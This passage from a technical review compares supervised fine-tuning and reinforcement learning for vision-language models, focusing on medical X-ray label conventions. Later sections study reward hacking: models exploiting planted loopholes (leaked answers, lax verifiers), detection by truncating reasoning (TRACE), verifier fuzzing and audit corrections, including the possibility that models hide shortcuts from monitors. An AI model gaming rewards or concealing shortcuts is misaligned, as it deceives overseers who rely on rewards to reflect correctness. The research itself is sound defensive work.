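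Each task had a text version and a version with images. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT and then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing. Their RL algorithm was PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. Under the unfamiliar rule, the scores were:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
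| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores give the percentage of hands solved, but the navigation scores give the percentage of individual steps that were correct. If steps were independent, a model that got 91.8% of them right would complete a little over 40% of ten-step routes, and one that got 45% right would complete about 0.03%. In the version with images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

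SFT failed because the example answers list the value of each card, and in training a king was always worth 10. The model therefore learned to write 10 for a king, and ignoring a sentence in the prompt that never changed did not increase its loss. Ignoring that sentence would not have reduced its reward under RL either. Both methods gave the model the same incentive, so RL's advantage must come from how it changes the model.

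Chu and colleagues also kept the rule fixed and changed the images. When they trained a model on black suits and tested it on red ones, RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2% and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. On routes in unfamiliar cities, RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8% and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so RL's large gain is 11 more completed routes (from 3 to 14), but SFT's loss is only one (from 3 to 2).

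### Five tries at every hand

This experiment gave RL an advantage over SFT. During RL, the model could try each hand up to five times and received a message from the verifier after each failure. In the test, a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. During SFT, the model learned to copy single perfect answers, so it never practised recovering from a mistake.

On the text version of the card game, RL's gain under the new rule depended heavily on the number of attempts. With the same computing budget each time, the gain was 5.99 points with ten attempts, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three and 0.48 with one. The one-attempt result is the most relevant here, because a model that labels an X-ray gets one attempt. That small gain is still much better than SFT's loss of 8.1 points. The card game is therefore good evidence that this kind of SFT did damage, but weaker evidence that RL taught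 something general.

Chu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran SFT again on examples that included wrong attempts and the verifier's replies, and the model still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT rather than its data. But these examples varied the mistakes, while the rule in the prompt presumably stayed the same. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin and colleagues attributed much of the failure to that fixed prompt. When they varied the instructions during training, SFT models adapted to new instructions in the same card game and in a box-pushing puzzle, and with written reasoning added they matched or beat RL.

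The claim that RL improved the model's vision needs a similar qualification. Card recognition improved with RL and worsened with SFT. Chu and colleagues call their reward outcome-based, but in the version with images it subtracted 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, and the navigation reward did the same for missed landmarks. Most VLM rewards check only the final answer. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, longer training with such a reward made a model better at geometry but worse at reading plots.

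RL also needed SFT to work here. Without it, the verifier could not score Llama's long, rambling answers, and every run failed. RL also failed after too much SFT. When it started from a checkpoint that got less than 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule, it could not restore the lost ability.

### Forgetting less

Other work supports the finding that SFT harms a model's other abilities more than RL does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared models after training on mathematics. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, RL could transfer reasoning skills to other tasks, including some that need no reasoning, while SFT made models worse at tasks that need no reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, that RL learns from the model's own answers and so tends to end up close to the original model, would account for this.

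In *ViSurf*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without any questions about charts or documents, then tested it on both. SFT lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 80.8% on charts and from 94.9% to 89.6% on documents. RL raised accuracy on charts to 86.7% and left it almost unchanged on documents, at 95.0%.

A second explanation is that the two methods learn from different examples. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, had Qwen models answer every training example eight times. They called an example easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns only from the medium examples, because it learns by comparing the rewards of answers in a group, while SFT also learns from the easy and hard ones.

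The researchers then ran SFT on each group separately. In one task, the model named the object in a photograph, and one of the tests used artworks showing the same kinds of object. Training on hard examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.1 points on photographs but lowered it by 14.1 points on artworks. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on photographs and 1.4 points on artworks.

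The next table shows average scores on four tests with unfamiliar data, two for naming objects and two for drawing a box around a described object. The first row, for the model before the main training, is calculated from the separate scores that Lu and colleagues report.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short warm-up | 57.7% | 59.1% |
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
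| GRPO on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%.) SFT without the hard examples did better than GRPO on average. GRPO gained only 0.6 and 0.4 points over the model before training, and it beat ordinary SFT mostly because ordinary SFT lowered the model's scores.

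Hard examples caused that loss even though they made up only 13.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's training set. A 5% share was enough to lower accuracy on artworks by 3.7 points. Hard examples also produced the largest updates. Wu and colleagues' formula predicts this, because SFT gives an answer more weight the less likely the model was to produce it.

Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters, GRPO beat SFT on medium examples by 5.6 points on artworks with the smaller model, but with the larger model the two methods tied.

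If difficulty does matter, RL with a two-valued reward would be safer than SFT for images whose stored labels follow an unusual rule. Such an image will often look hard because all the model's answers miss the label. Those answers would then earn the same reward, so GRPO would skip the image, while SFT would copy its label. Under a Jaccard reward like ChexReason's, answers that all miss the full list can still earn different partial scores, in which case the model does learn from the image.

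### The same questions with worked solutions

Yu and colleagues tested the belief that RL is simply better than SFT. They drew the training questions for both methods from the same collection of visual reasoning problems. For SFT, two Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters generated solutions, which the researchers filtered for quality by rejection sampling. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

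| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% |

SFT did better with the three weaker models and GRPO did better with the strongest, but the differences were small. SFT with 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO with 20,000.

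Both methods used the same questions, but supervised fine-tuning had more to learn from. It trained weaker models to copy worked solutions from stronger ones, and these contain much more information than the final answers used in reinforcement learning. As in Berger and colleagues' comparison, the results of supervised fine-tuning are therefore partly due to the stronger models.

On five visual benchmarks that need little reasoning, SFT and GRPO usually finished within two points of each other. Both slightly lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score, from 69.3% before training to 67.4% after SFT and 67.1% after GRPO. Larger differences on individual tests cancel out in these averages, so using only one test could have clearly favored either method. GRPO scored 70.1% and SFT 64.4% on multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, but SFT led by 55.6% to 48.9% on a hard set of open-ended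 questions.

The models were also evaluated on three text-only tests. SFT scored slightly higher than GRPO, but SFT followed by GRPO scored at least as high as SFT alone. These results are evidence against the view that only RL transfers, but they don't suggest that adding RL does harm.

SFT did not do the damage here that it did in the card game. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the solutions came from the same model family, and so resembled what the models would have written anyway. When they used solutions from a mixture of other sources, SFT lowered scores on other tasks more. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions averaged 53.2% on reasoning benchmarks, practically the same as GRPO's 53.1%.

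### When the reward is deceptive

When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the reward kept rising, while accuracy on held-out mathematics benchmarks rose at first, levelled off and then fell. They call such rewards deceptive. The reward weighted matching the stored answer at 0.9 and formatting at 0.1, so better formatting could directly add at most 0.1 to the reward.

They describe this as reward hacking, but it may be ordinary overfitting. The model trained on each question twice, and the benchmarks came from other sources. Scores on unseen questions from the training collection would help distinguish the two explanations. If those scores fell too, the model had fitted individual questions. If they kept rising while benchmark scores fell, it had learned something specific to the collection, which would be much closer to learning a dataset's semantics.

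Running SFT first reduced the problem. The model then earned less reward on the training questions but scored higher on the benchmarks, so choosing between the two runs by their reward curves would have meant picking the worse model.

### What the model can already do

RL can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so the starting model should affect how well RL works on both old and new data. Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, using twelve sets of small medical images turned into multiple-choice questions. They ran GRPO on one task at a time, starting from either the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B or OctoMed, which had already undergone extensive medical SFT.

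RL raised accuracy on the task it trained on, and often on the same organs scanned from another angle. The gains were smaller when the model trained on organ scans and was tested on pneumonia in chest X-rays. Accuracy hardly changed when the test used a different kind of image, such as tissue slides after training on retinal scans. Pass@16 sometimes fell, mostly when RL started from the general-purpose model and the test was very different from the training task. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that RL sharpens what a model can already do and may narrow the range of answers it can reach.

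Pass@16 is a doubtful measure of ability on multiple-choice questions, though. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 99%, while a model that gives the same wrong answer sixteen times scores zero on that question. The drops in pass@16 may therefore show only that RL made the models more consistent. The weak gains in accuracy on distant tasks are better evidence for the conclusion.

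Their blood cell results suggest that medical SFT taught OctoMed which name goes with which appearance. A simple classifier that used the output of Qwen's image encoder identified 96.2% of the cells, so the encoder already separated the types. When Qwen had to choose the name itself, it was right 13.2% of the time, about what guessing among eight types would give. OctoMed scored 76.0%, although its encoder was no better than Qwen's on the classifier test. QoQ-Med, a medical model trained with RL, scored 14.0%. Other groups built these models with different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

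Liu and colleagues' *ViSurf* experiments support the same point under closer control, with the same inputs and number of steps for each method. SFT trained the model to reproduce only final answers. In one task, the model had to outline a described object or report that the image did not contain it. It correctly reported missing objects 1.8% of the time before training, 3.3% after SFT, 0% after RL, and 52.1% after SFT followed by RL. Shen and colleagues' model drew surplus boxes because its reward did not penalise them. In *ViSurf*, RL alone more likely failed because the model hardly ever sampled the right answer.

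Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at chance on finding defects in factory products. RL left it there, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.50, while SFT raised it to 0.66. The model was already fairly good at locating items on a computer screen, where RL raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.5% and SFT lowered it to 55.4%. The older Qwen2-VL-7B did not follow this pattern. It started at 0.60 on the factory images and got slightly worse with either method. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that GRPO fails when a model knows too little about a field to produce answers worth rewarding.

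Med-R1's subtitle includes the phrase "generalizable medical reasoning". In Jeddi and colleagues' tests, the model averaged 52.6% on six medical benchmarks, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 56.5%. This comparison is unfair because Med-R1 has only 2 billion parameters. Testing its claim of broad transfer would require comparing it with its own starting model. MedVLThinker, which has 7 billion parameters, also scored below Qwen, at 53.6%.

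Jeddi and colleagues trained their own model by applying GRPO to OctoMed, using 8,000 questions from one collection, and compared scores before and after. The score on that collection rose by 3.5 points. On the five other benchmarks, the model gained 2.5 to 6.5 points on three, stayed level on one and lost half a point on the last. RL after extensive medical SFT can thus improve results on other medical datasets, at least when the questions have the same general form.

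### When the right answer changes

Most of these tests changed the images or the task but kept the meaning of a correct answer. A new label convention changes which answer is correct. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) studied an extreme case with four board games. Each image shows a finished game, and the prompt gives either the standard rule, such as three in a row wins, or the reverse, where three in a row loses. The model has to name the winner or the loser, so random guessing is right half the time.

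Before any extra training, 14 models averaged 67.1% accuracy under the standard rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. Much of this drop came from the word "winner". When Alam replaced it with the invented word "KAP", accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy fell back to 53.5%. The models apparently relied on a fixed notion of winning instead of the rule they were given.

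Alam then trained two Qwen models on 8,192 questions under a single rule, using SFT for one version of each and GRPO for the other. Both methods raised accuracy on new boards under the trained rule and lowered it below the untrained model's level under the opposite rule. SFT usually produced the larger gain and the larger drop.

This result does not establish an advantage for RL, because the two effects are linked. If a model ignores the stated rule and is right 70% of the time under one rule, it must be right 30% of the time under the other. If it improves to 90% under the first, it must fall to 10% under the second. A method that has learned less will therefore look more robust. A fair comparison would stop both methods at the same accuracy under the trained rule, as Shenfeld and colleagues did when they measured forgetting.

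RL helped under a new rule in the card game but hurt under one in Alam's games, probably because the old and new rules have more in common in the card game. A model that has practised making 24 with kings worth 10 can reuse most of its arithmetic when kings are worth 13. In Alam's games, the new rule reverses every answer. Overlap also decided the outcome for the two hypothetical hospitals. Another difference is that the model in the card game could try again after an error.

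Training on both the standard and reversed rules worked better. Alam trained models this way on two of the games and tested them on the other two. RL and SFT both improved results under both rules, but RL did better on the standard rules and SFT did better on the reversed ones. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that SFT models follow instructions better when their training instructions vary.

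In a further experiment, the rule stayed the same between training and testing, and only the pictures changed. Alam trained the models to count legs on simple drawings of birds and other animals, some with unusual numbers of legs, and tested them on more realistic pictures of animals with an abnormal number. Before training, both Qwen models scored zero on the realistic pictures. After training, the smaller model reached 34.6% with SFT and 23.1% with RL, and the larger one reached 21.8% with SFT and 22.2% with RL. Neither method helped much with counting other things.

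*ChestPheNoT* comes closest to testing a change of label convention in medicine, although its models read radiology reports rather than X-rays. The labelling program CheXbert produced its training labels from reports from the Boston hospital. SFT taught the models to reproduce those labels with supporting quotations, and GRPO then rewarded agreement with CheXbert's labels. People labelled the three test sets. One used the training categories, another applied a different scheme to reports from the same hospital, and the third applied that scheme to NIH reports. The table gives pooled F1 for findings that are present, before and after GRPO.

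| Parameters | Boston, same scheme | Boston, different scheme | NIH, different scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83.0 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 79.9 | 75.2 → 78.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 83.7 → 84.0 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 79.6 → 81.1 |
| 3 billion | 84.2 → 84.2 | 79.8 → 81.3 | 82.3 → 84.6 |

The middle column is the most informative, because the hospital stays the same and only the labelling changes. Rewarding models for agreeing with one program did not make any of them agree less with people who followed another scheme. For the largest model, the 95% confidence interval is 0.5 to 2.7 points for the gain in that column and −0.1 to 4.6 points for the NIH gain.

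The gains are small, each comes from one training run, and further SFT might have produced them too. To score the second scheme, the researchers merged some categories, such as by counting several specific findings as Lung Opacity, which reduced the vocabulary mismatch. Findings in a report are also stated in words, so the models were less likely to confuse a labeling convention with how a finding looks. Even so, this is the most direct test of whether RL on one set of labels harms performance under another, and it showed no harm.

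### Why the studies disagree

The table below compares the experiments. For the two that ran RL only after SFT, the last two columns describe the same comparison.

| Study | What SFT copied | What changed in the test | RL compared with the model before RL | RL compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Single perfect answers | The stated rule, or the images | Better | Much better |
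| Lu and colleagues | Names and boxes | The kind of image or description | Slightly better | Better |
| Liu and colleagues, *ViSurf* | Final answers | The task | Level or better | Better |
| Yu and colleagues | Solutions from related models | The task, or no images | Mixed | About level |
| Alam | Answers under one rule | The stated rule, which reversed every answer | Worse | Less bad |
| *ChestPheNoT* | A program's labels, with quotations | The labelling scheme and the hospital | Slightly better | Slightly better |
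| Berger and colleagues | A stronger model's reasoning | The labelling scheme and the hospital | Worse | Worse |

SFT's results vary far more than RL's. SFT nearly wiped out a skill when the model was trained on bare answers under a single fixed rule, but it matched RL when the model was trained on full solutions close to its own style. RL usually changed performance on unfamiliar data by a few points in either direction, with Chu and colleagues' navigation task the main exception. Which method appears to generalise better can therefore depend simply on how well the SFT was done, including the quality of the solutions it used.

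The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, as it did for ChexReason. It also matters for Lu and colleagues' main experiment, where GRPO beat SFT but barely improved on the untrained model.

When a model scores lower after RL than it did before, the drop is harder to attribute to the quality of its SFT stage. This happened to Alam's models and to ChexReason, and in both cases the test used a different standard for which answers were correct. These drops are consistent with the idea that a reward can tie a model to one labelling convention. However, *ChestPheNoT* also changed the labelling, and its scores held steady or rose. The difference may come from the partial overlap between its two labelling schemes, its use of text instead of images, or chance variation in single training runs, and none of these experiments can separate those possibilities.

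## How can the problem be tested for and reduced?

A test could separate these explanations by changing the hospital and the labelling rules one at a time. Both changed together when Berger and colleagues moved from Stanford images to NIH images. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to score the model on images from the training hospital and from another hospital, using both the training labelling rules and a different set. They would measure all four scores before and after RL.

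### Four scores, before and after

Suppose a model trains on Boston images with CheXpert labels, and its macro-F1 is 0.40 in all four combinations before RL. The table gives six invented sets of scores after RL, with the most natural interpretation of each.

| What RL did (invented scores) | Boston images, CheXpert rules | Boston images, NIH rules | NIH images, CheXpert rules | NIH images, NIH rules |
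|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Fitted the convention | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Fitted cues in Boston's images | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Improved diagnosis and fitted the convention | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Fitted quirks of Boston's own labels | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Damaged the model | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

A model that fitted the convention and a model that fitted Boston's image cues have the same scores in the outer columns, 0.46 and 0.34, so only the middle columns can distinguish them. Berger and colleagues had results for neither middle column, although their Stanford test partly substitutes for a test on new images under the training rules.

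One number summarises how much more the model gained under the training rules:

convention effect = ½ [(Δ_BC − Δ_BN) + (Δ_NC − Δ_NN)]

Here Δ is the change in score after RL. The first letter stands for the images (Boston or NIH) and the second for the rules (CheXpert or NIH). The effect is 0.11 for the model that fitted the convention and 0.01 for the model that fitted image cues. Swapping the roles of images and rules gives a source effect, which is 0.01 for the first model and 0.11 for the second.

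A model can show a convention effect even if its score rises everywhere. The model that improved at diagnosis and also fitted the convention did this, with an effect of 0.08. Gains only on Boston images under CheXpert rules would suggest something narrower, such as a phrase that only Boston radiologists use and that the labelling program misreads.

*ChestPheNoT* covers three of the four combinations for written reports, and lacks only NIH reports labelled under the training scheme.

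### Labels, categories and seeds

The two labelling conventions have to differ enough for their effect to be visible. Running a second labelling program on the same reports takes little effort, but the two programs that other researchers ran on the Boston reports disagreed so rarely that a convention effect would hardly show. Labels from images and labels from reports differ much more. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), people labelled the same 650 cases from images and from reports. After settling their disagreements, the image readers had marked 136 pleural effusions. The two report readers marked 92 and 93, and had no label for effusion in about two-thirds of cases. If missing labels count as negative, a model that reproduced the settled image labels perfectly could therefore score an F1 of at most 0.81 against the first report reader.

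Averages being compared must also cover the same categories. Suppose RL lowers F1 from 0.40 to 0.37 on each of four findings that both conventions include, and raises it from 0.20 to 0.70 on a fifth that only the training convention includes. The five-label average rises from 0.36 to 0.44, while the four-label average falls from 0.40 to 0.37. The opposite changes suggest that the model has fitted the training convention, even though its F1 on the shared findings fell equally under both. Chapagai and colleagues avoided this problem by matching twelve findings across three collections and leaving out hernia, which had no counterpart outside the NIH labels.

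Matching categories can introduce its own bias. *ChestPheNoT* merged several categories to score its models under the second scheme. A large Qwen model with no training on the task then beat the CheXbert labelling program on the Boston reports, by 82.4 to 80.1, so the merging probably favoured some systems. Researchers should decide how to match categories before they see any scores.

A labelling convention that marks more cases as positive also favours a model that names more findings, even if the convention and the model use the same criteria for what each finding looks like. Cohen and colleagues removed this effect by choosing each classifier's best cut-off on the test data. Rafferty and Rajan set cut-offs on the original hospital's data, which is closer to how a classifier would be used at a new hospital. A VLM that writes a list has no cut-off, but researchers could ask it about one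 finding at a time and rank patients by the probability it gives to "yes". If the ranking stays as accurate while F1 falls, the model has probably changed how readily it names findings, not how well it recognises them.

Repeated runs are needed because RL results vary between seeds. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds (an invented figure), ChexReason's drop of 0.056 on NIH images would be less than two standard deviations. With five runs, the standard error of the average would be 0.013, and an average drop of 0.056 would be clear. ChexReason's RL stage was small enough to repeat easily, so most of the work would be for radiologists, who would have to produce the second set of labels. Researchers should also run the missing comparison with further SFT on the same labels.

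### Detecting the problem during training

Developers can test for particular shortcuts with little effort, for example by renaming the objects in a puzzle or cutting a benchmark question short. But Moya and colleagues prove that no general test can rely on the training record alone. They compare two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The model samples the same answers and receives the same rewards in both, so an alarm based on those records would go off equally often. A developer therefore needs either outside information about correctness or an assumption about what cheating looks like.

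Developers can test for the problem by having an independent judge, either a person or a stronger model, grade a random sample of rewarded answers at intervals, and tracking whether the share of wrong ones grows. If the judge rejects 10 of 200 answers, the 95% interval for that share is roughly 3% to 9%, so a rise to 15% would be easy to detect. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate applies the same idea to answers whose reward went up. GPT-4o was the judge when Huang and colleagues' model learned to answer with a bracket.

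This works only if the judge doesn't share the verifier's mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A judge can also follow a different convention from the people who labelled the test set. In *ChestPheNoT*, GPT-4.1 checked whether quoted evidence supported each finding. It accepted 89% of the evidence for findings marked present but only 42% for those marked uncertain. About two-thirds of the evidence for uncertain findings consisted of words like "stable" or "unchanged". The labellers counted such words as signs of uncertainty, but the judge was instructed not to. A developer who saw only the 42% could have mistaken this difference in definitions for poor performance by the model.

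### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward plotted against the share of reasoning kept.

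In an invented example, suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that solves the problem earns rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, for a score of 0.33. A model that has found the answer in the prompt earns 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.95. TRACE flags an answer if its score is above the model's average score before RL.

The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one task, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to solve the problem normally and then add a minus sign. Their reasoning looked sound, but when they were forced to answer before finishing it, their answers were already negative. To identify which answers were hacks, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one or closed the loophole in the verifier.

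With the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 at detecting hacks by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1. TRACE also worked when only a quarter of the training problems contained hints. Sorting answers by score then let a language model identify the planted loophole without being told what to look for.

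Each of the assumptions can fail:

- On multiple-choice questions and some logic puzzles, a model can guess early, so its reasoning says little about effort.
- A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer gets a high score without cheating. The researchers suggest correcting for this with questions known to have no loophole.
- If the model already cheats before RL, the threshold is too high.
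- If developers penalise high scores during training, the model may learn to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning. The researchers expect this but did not test it.

TRACE would probably miss a label convention, because writing "Lung Opacity" takes no less effort than writing "pneumonia", and choosing from 14 labels is close to multiple choice. The method is better suited to leaked answers and faulty checkers than to X-ray labels. It also requires extra computing, since the model must answer several times for each piece of reasoning.

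### Testing the verifier first

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers before training starts by fuzzing them, a method software engineers use to find bugs by running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. A script generates known kinds of wrong answers, and the verifier intended for training and a stricter one both grade them. The developer inspects every answer that only the first verifier accepts, adds a check, and repeats with new kinds of wrong answers.

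Ray tested verifiers with bugs put in on purpose. The arithmetic verifier took the first number in the text as the answer and accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory final answers made no difference, but then tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A random search through a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

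These rates don't measure how common such bugs are, but Ray also tested existing software. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking a final answer, and a more lenient teacher might have accepted them too. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program rejected all 80 faulty commands because it could not read any of them, so a checker that accepts nothing faulty may not be working at all.

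Fuzzing takes little compute, and Ray ran everything without a graphics processor. But Ray did not train a language model on a repaired verifier, so the study did not measure how much the repair would improve training. The stricter verifier also defines what counts as an error, and Zhang's audit of programming tests showed how often a strict test can be wrong. Fuzzing also can't repair a label convention, because a program may compare two lists of X-ray labels correctly even when the stored list is wrong.

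Developers can sometimes close a loophole by working out what reward a useless answer would get. *ChestPheNoT* gave part of its reward for valid formatting, and an empty list is validly formatted, so it set the whole reward to zero for an empty list whenever the report contained findings.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when a faulty verifier does harm. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls at the same time if

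p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the wrong share rises from 20% to 40%, correctness falls from 48% to 42%.

They also derive when the wrong share grows. Let s_C, s_W and s_R be the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. The wrong share grows when

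(s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q ‖s_W − s_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if moving from rejected towards correct answers favours the accepted errors even more. If it is negative, it can limit the errors. The second term is never negative and grows as errors become more common, so errors can reinforce themselves. In small simulations, correctness rose throughout when errors began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

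The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers, which reveals whether they are really correct. From the audits, the developer estimates h, the direction that makes accepted errors more likely. Simply moving against h could also make correct answers less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. The projected audit correction therefore removes the part of h that lies along g, the direction that raises acceptance:

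u = −λ [h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g]

The correction u is added to the ordinary update with strength λ. For a small step, u doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, so correct answers replace the accepted errors it removes. The proof requires audits that cover all the accepted errors and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's influence. Partial audits can be enough if the correction they produce points in roughly the right direction.

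Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
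| GRPO with projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 checks per run instead of 293 and lowered correctness by only two points. With the projection, correctness reached 85% after five rounds, compared with 66% without it, but the projection made no lasting difference. Most of the benefit evidently came from the audits. The experiment did not test the simpler option of withdrawing the reward for each error an audit finds.

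Seventy-two checks would be a small job for a radiologist, but this task was unusually favourable because one trick worked on every prompt and the audits were always right. Wrong X-ray labels also cause the verifier to reject some correct diagnoses, and auditing only accepted answers would miss these errors.

### Training on several conventions

Berger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training on several datasets or designing a reward that penalises fitting a convention. The two hypothetical hospitals show why training on several datasets could work. Suppose every image has a label from each hospital, and the reward is the average agreement with the two. Always giving the true diagnosis still earns 0.80. The best policy earns only 0.84, because it beats the true diagnosis only on the 4% of images where both labels are wrong. This gain of 0.04 compares with 0.20 when the labels come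 from one hospital.

The benefit disappears if each image has only its own hospital's label and the model can recognise the hospital. The model can then apply each hospital's convention to that hospital's images and earn a reward of 1.00. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier recognised the source almost every time, so simply pooling public datasets may teach a model each dataset's convention rather than prevent it from learning any.

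Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of pooling datasets on ordinary supervised classifiers. A classifier trained on all their datasets outperformed nearly all those trained on one, but they attributed this to its training set including data from the test hospital. They also trained a network with a separate output for each finding in each dataset and penalized divergence between outputs for the same finding. The outputs for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still did not merge. They advise against fine-tuning on a hospital's own data because the model may only adapt to local bias.

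In RL, the closest measurement comes from Alam's board games, where training on both rules improved performance on new games. Pooling datasets requires little work beyond matching their categories, while labelling every image under two conventions requires a second reading of each image.

### Stating the convention

A prompt could instead tell the model which convention to use. The label distribution p(y|x, c) would still depend on the circumstances of labelling, c, but the model would be given c. This adds only a few words to each prompt, but someone has to write the rules down, and nobody can usefully write down a labelling program's errors.

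Stating the labeling convention in detail may harm the performance of a model that has not been fine-tuned. Berger and colleagues tried nine prompts on the original MedGemma. A prompt with strict definitions for each label had a macro-F1 of 0.170, while one that asked for a free description had 0.270. In the card game, SFT taught the model to ignore a rule that never changed, so a stated convention would probably have to vary during training to have any effect. Varying the convention is still only a proposal for RL on X-rays.

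### Relabelling a subset

Experts could relabel some of the training images, which would correct the training target itself. Researchers have mostly used expert labels for testing. These labels are expensive, and in PadChest, a Spanish collection of about 161,000 X-rays, people reviewed only 27% of the reports. Relabelling ChexReason's whole RL set would take only 1,000 readings, but the effect on RL is untested.

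Expert labels also follow a convention. Cohen and colleagues found that when two groups relabelled some of the same NIH images for lung opacity, their labels agreed at an F1 of 73%. A model rewarded for matching one group's labels would therefore still be marked wrong on some images under the other's. Having several experts read each image would reduce each one's influence, but it would cost several times as much.

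### Supervised fine-tuning before RL

Researchers have measured the effect of an SFT stage more than that of the other changes, with mixed results. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the training reward and raised benchmark scores. ChexReason's performance on NIH images fell despite such a stage. In Kumar and colleagues' speech experiments, SFT on faulty transcripts removed most of RL's protection against errors. An SFT stage seems to help when its examples are better than the labels used in RL, and to do harm when they contain the same errors as those labels.

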